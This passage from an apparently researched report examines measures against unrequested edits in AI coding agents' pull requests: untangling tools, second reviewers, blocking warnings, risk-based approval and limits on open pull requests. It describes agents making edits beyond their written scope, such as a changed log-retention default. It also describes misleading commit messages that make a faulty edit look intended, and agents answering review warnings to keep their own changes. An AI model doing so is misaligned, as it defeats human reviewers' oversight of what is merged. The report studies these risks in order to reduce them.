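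The commits turn a starting version V₀ into V₁, V₂, ..., Vₖ. Every version after V₀ must run, and Vₖ must be identical to the code the original patch would have produced. RucTangle therefore separates unrelated edits but never removes them.

Jiang and colleagues compared it with four other methods on 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for Python projects.

| Method | Patches that ran after every commit | Average commits per patch | Tests broken along the way |
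|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 72.5% | 11.2 | 20.9% |
| One commit per hunk | 62.6% | 29.7 | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 79.4% | 6.5 | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 73.8% | 7.5 | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 100% | 8.6 | 1.7% |

The 100% partly follows from RucTangle's design, because the tool merges commits until they run. Leaving every patch whole would also have produced 100%, but RucTangle left only 0.8% of them whole. The result in the last column is more impressive, because the tool doesn't use test results when it groups the edits.

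It is less certain whether each commit has a single purpose. Jiang and colleagues had no reference answer to check against, so they measured how evenly newly passing tests were spread across the commits. RucTangle did better than the other methods on this measure. But an edit like the log-file line makes no test pass, so the measure can't show whether it ended up in its own commit.

Splitting took an average of 276 seconds per patch. That seems worthwhile given the value of a reviewer's time, provided the result helps the reviewer. Jiang and colleagues did not test that, but they did test whether splitting helps agents repair faulty patches. They gathered 453 agent patches that had broken something, and gave repair agents RucTangle's commits along with a pointer to the commit that had probably caused the fault. The success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0%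 for another. Of four other models tried on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse.

Some of the gain probably comes from the pointer, since commits from Armchr and Atomizer, which had no pointer, helped less. Five of the six models also broke working code more often with RucTangle's help. The closest evidence for human reviewers is still di Biase and colleagues' experiment, in which separating two changes did not help people find more defects.

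A commit message can also make a bad edit look deliberate. In one of the faulty patches, an agent had deleted line breaks that a program needed. RucTangle put the deletion in its own commit, but the message described the line breaks as "redundant". One repair agent found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but kept questioning that fix because of the message until it ran out of steps. A commit message such as "Shorten log retention to save disk space" might mislead a reviewer in the same way.

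A separate commit is easier for a maintainer to remove before the merge or revert afterwards, which is its main practical benefit. GitHub merges all of a pull request's commits together, so someone has to remove the unwanted one first. If the project squashes commits when it merges, maintainers can't later revert that commit on its own.

### A second reviewer

A second person has less stake in merging the change than the developer who ran the agent. If a project uses GitHub's required approvals, they must come from someone other than that developer.

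Review by such a second person was uncommon in the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues examined. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. That is much higher than the roughly 12% that Agarwal and colleagues found for early 2026, but Amplifying's sample was small and its figure may count only formal reviews.

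No study appears to have tested whether a second reviewer gets more unrelated edits removed. A second reviewer might not help, because they usually know less about the task and may rely on someone else's judgement. For example, Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that maintainers of Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine he helps maintain, increasingly seem to approve pull requests only because a coding agent has approved them. Lamb now reviews approved pull requests before they are merged and asks for changes where he thinks they're needed.

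An AI model from a different company is a cheaper second reviewer. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) criticises the Claude Code team for using Claude in every automated review, since copies of one model can share the same blind spots. The blogger checked 51 cases in which another model had reviewed a change after Claude. The other model found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

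These figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and some of the bugs arrived in commits made after Claude's review. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. None of the examples is a scope warning. A different model would have the same difficulty with scope as Claude if nobody told it what the task was.

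### Warnings that someone must fix or answer

One rule blocks a pull request from merging until someone has either made the requested change or explained why not. GitHub's setting that requires conversations to be resolved before merging comes close to this, and people can add a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment. According to @IT, every finding from the Claude Code team's automated reviewer blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes the thread with a reason. In the version Anthropic sells, though, findings neither approve nor block a pull request, according to its documentation.

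The best evidence that blocking objections change code comes from a few examples at DataFusion, where Lamb uses GitHub's "Request changes" far more than he used to. In one pull request, he asked the author several times to read the long comments in the code and explain them in their own words. The number of added lines fell from 1,526 to 1,164. Another pull request started with more than 1,200 changed lines of tests and code, and the merged version had 191.

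Lamb chose these examples because they went well, and they mostly concern bloated work on the requested change, so they are only indirect evidence about unrelated edits. But they show that a maintainer who persists can get a much smaller diff. DataFusion now also puts pressure on very prolific authors by closing their pull requests much sooner if they leave review comments unanswered or reply with unedited agent output.

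Compulsory answers take time. In the earlier example of 20 automated comments at two minutes each, the maintainer could sensibly skip the batch, but under this rule someone has to spend the 40 minutes. An agent can answer instead, but the Claude Code team found that agents act on even trivial comments, which leads to another round of review. One of the team's pull requests, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also highlights, went through more than 50 rounds overnight. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was mostly finding old problems a few at a time.

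According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of pull requests that passed within one round of review and fixes rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Reviews finish sooner, but these figures don't show whether they catch more.

An agent can also defeat the purpose of the rule. Osmani (2026) says in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly handles review comments before the author returns. This reduces interruptions and makes sense for a failed test or a merge conflict. But if the agent that changed the log-file default also justifies keeping the change, the record will contain a plausible reason that no person has considered. A better rule for scope warnings would let an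 agent undo the edit but let only a person decide to keep it.

The rule also applies only to warnings that the reviewer posts. In the Claude Code process, other agents vote on each finding, and findings without enough votes aren't posted. The process also drops findings that concern only style or tidying, which probably reduces noise a lot but may remove scope warnings too. An objection to the 120 reformatted lines might be dropped this way, since their behaviour hasn't changed. An objection to the log-file line should get past this filter because it concerns behaviour, but the voting agents might reject it because a 7-day limit isn't a bug.

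The filter may remove only suggestions to tidy code and let through complaints about unrequested tidying. Teams using the public version can reduce the uncertainty by listing unrequested edits as something to flag in a file the reviewer reads. The Claude Code team records how people respond to the reviewer's comments, including whether they fixed the problem, called the comment wrong or said the behaviour was intended. If the team labelled warnings about unrequested edits separately, it could produce the missing count of how often people merge those edits anyway.

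Django, a widely used web framework, instead disabled automated reviews in its repository. Its maintainers wrote in a forum post that such reviews tend to add noise and give people more to sort through. Contributors may still use AI tools on their own computers. The post has no figures from before and after the decision. Django loses any correct scope warnings the tools would have posted, but its reviewers' comments are mixed in with fewer automated ones. Since developers have tended to act on people's comments much more often than on automated ones, this could be a good trade for a project with enough attentive reviewers.

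### Human approval set by risk

Skipping harmless changes would give reviewers more time for those that could do serious damage. On the Claude Code team, a classifier assigns each change a risk level, which determines how many people must approve it.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use, additions that the team can switch off | None, if automated reviews pass |
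| Medium | Ordinary product changes and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still request another person's review when the risk level doesn't require it, and changes to some files always need human review. An agent's approval never counts as a human one. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, so the process doesn't guarantee an independent reviewer. Simon Willison, a developer who published a transcript of a session with team members, reports that people still review critical changes, while automated review increasingly covers the outer parts of the product.

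This approach could help with unrelated edits because the classifier reads the change as well as its title. If an agent was asked to correct documentation and also changed how long the application keeps its logs, the new log setting could raise the risk level and trigger human review. But a classifier that rates the pull request as a whole might miss one setting among 160 harmless lines. Basing the risk level on the most serious hunk would be safer, and splitting the change first would make this easier. No error rates for the classifiers appear to be public.

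Wang reports that merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are the company's own figures, and there was no control group. They are encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

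Risk-based approval may also have contributed little to the improvement. Anthropic released better models during the same period, and the process includes many other checks. The team can switch off a faulty feature without reverting the code, so some mistakes may never appear in the revert rate. Most unrelated edits wouldn't appear there either.

Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, had a less favourable experience. Its merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents grew roughly in proportion, according to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, which concerns reverts rather than incidents, but it is a reason not to expect the same result elsewhere.

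The Claude Code process can't automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want that ability before they let more changes merge without human approval. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) puts the average cost of an automated review at $15 to $25, so a team that runs 100 a month would pay $1,500 to $2,500.

### Limits on open pull requests

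A project can also reduce review load by limiting how many pull requests each contributor has open. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account had opened 12 in under three hours. The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts, so that they have to choose which ones matter most.

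The number was still climbing on 1 December, according to Lamb. It might have climbed faster without the limit, but a cap on each person doesn't limit the number of people, and the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled from June to October. A related change had a clearer result. After DataFusion moved its automated tests to contributors' own allowance of computing time, the wait for tests to start on its repository fell from more than seven hours on the worst days to minutes.

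The limit could encourage tangled changes. A contributor who has two pull requests open and three unrelated fixes ready can submit all three by combining them into one pull request. Lamb doesn't report this happening, but a project with such a limit should watch for it. The project could remove much of the incentive by exempting pull requests that contributors open only because a reviewer asked them to split another one.

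Limits are also harder on newcomers. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and established GitHub accounts. He admits that this makes it harder for new contributors to build a record, but he found that constantly reviewing new pull requests left longtime contributors waiting for weeks. Reviewers could spend the time saved on closer review, although DataFusion has no figures on whether they now catch more unrelated edits.

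### The login fix with every measure in place

Suppose a team uses all seven measures, but the agent still reformats the 120 lines and changes the log-file default, both of which the written scope forbids. The automatic check flags both edits, but it also wrongly flags the helper function that the new timeout needs.

The untangling tool then splits the pull request into three commits, one for the login fix, one for the reformatting and one for the log-file change. It gives the last commit the message "Reduce log retention to save disk space." A second developer, who didn't set the task, can see that the log-file change has nothing to do with logging in, but might assume from the message that someone asked for it.

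The warnings block the merge until somebody answers them. If the agent is allowed to answer, it may repeat its point about disk space and close the thread. If a person has to answer, the developer who wrote the scope will probably realise that nobody asked for shorter retention and will remove the commit. The same developer can reject the warning about the helper function in a few seconds.

Whether to accept the reformatting is less clear. Moving it to a new pull request would be tidier, but the contributor may already have three open. The team could reasonably accept the reformatted lines after checking that they change only the layout. It would then be merging a flagged edit, but with a recorded reason and without the log-file change.

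Because the pull request changes login code, the risk classifier would probably route it to at least one human for approval. Approval alone wouldn't have protected the logs, since the approver might look only at the login code. The important steps were flagging the one line that mattered and requiring someone who knew the task to decide whether to keep it.

### Which measures have the best evidence

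Researchers have tested three of the seven measures, at least partly, on mixed patches or on edits and actions outside a task. They are listed here from best to least supported.

1. A written scope, especially with tools that enforce it. Experiments compared agents with and without these limits, and unrequested edits fell sharply in one set-up. The benefit was much smaller in others.
2. Splitting mixed changes. RucTangle reliably separates large agent patches into commits that run, but nobody has shown that this changes what people merge.
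3. Comparing each hunk with the scope. The closest test is of RefUntangle, the clean-up tool by Tian and colleagues, which they did not try on working fixes.

Only individual cases support the rule that someone must fix or answer each warning. In DataFusion's examples and the celestia-core thread, flagged code shrank or disappeared after a maintainer insisted. These cases are weaker evidence than the researchers' tests, but they are the only evidence here about what a project finally merged.

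Any effect of the other three measures on unrelated edits is inferred. Anthropic's revert figures support risk-based approval, but they cover the whole process. A second human reviewer is a sensible precaution that has not been directly tested for this purpose. The case for limiting open pull requests is the weakest, since DataFusion's queue kept growing and a limit gives contributors a reason to combine unrelated changes.
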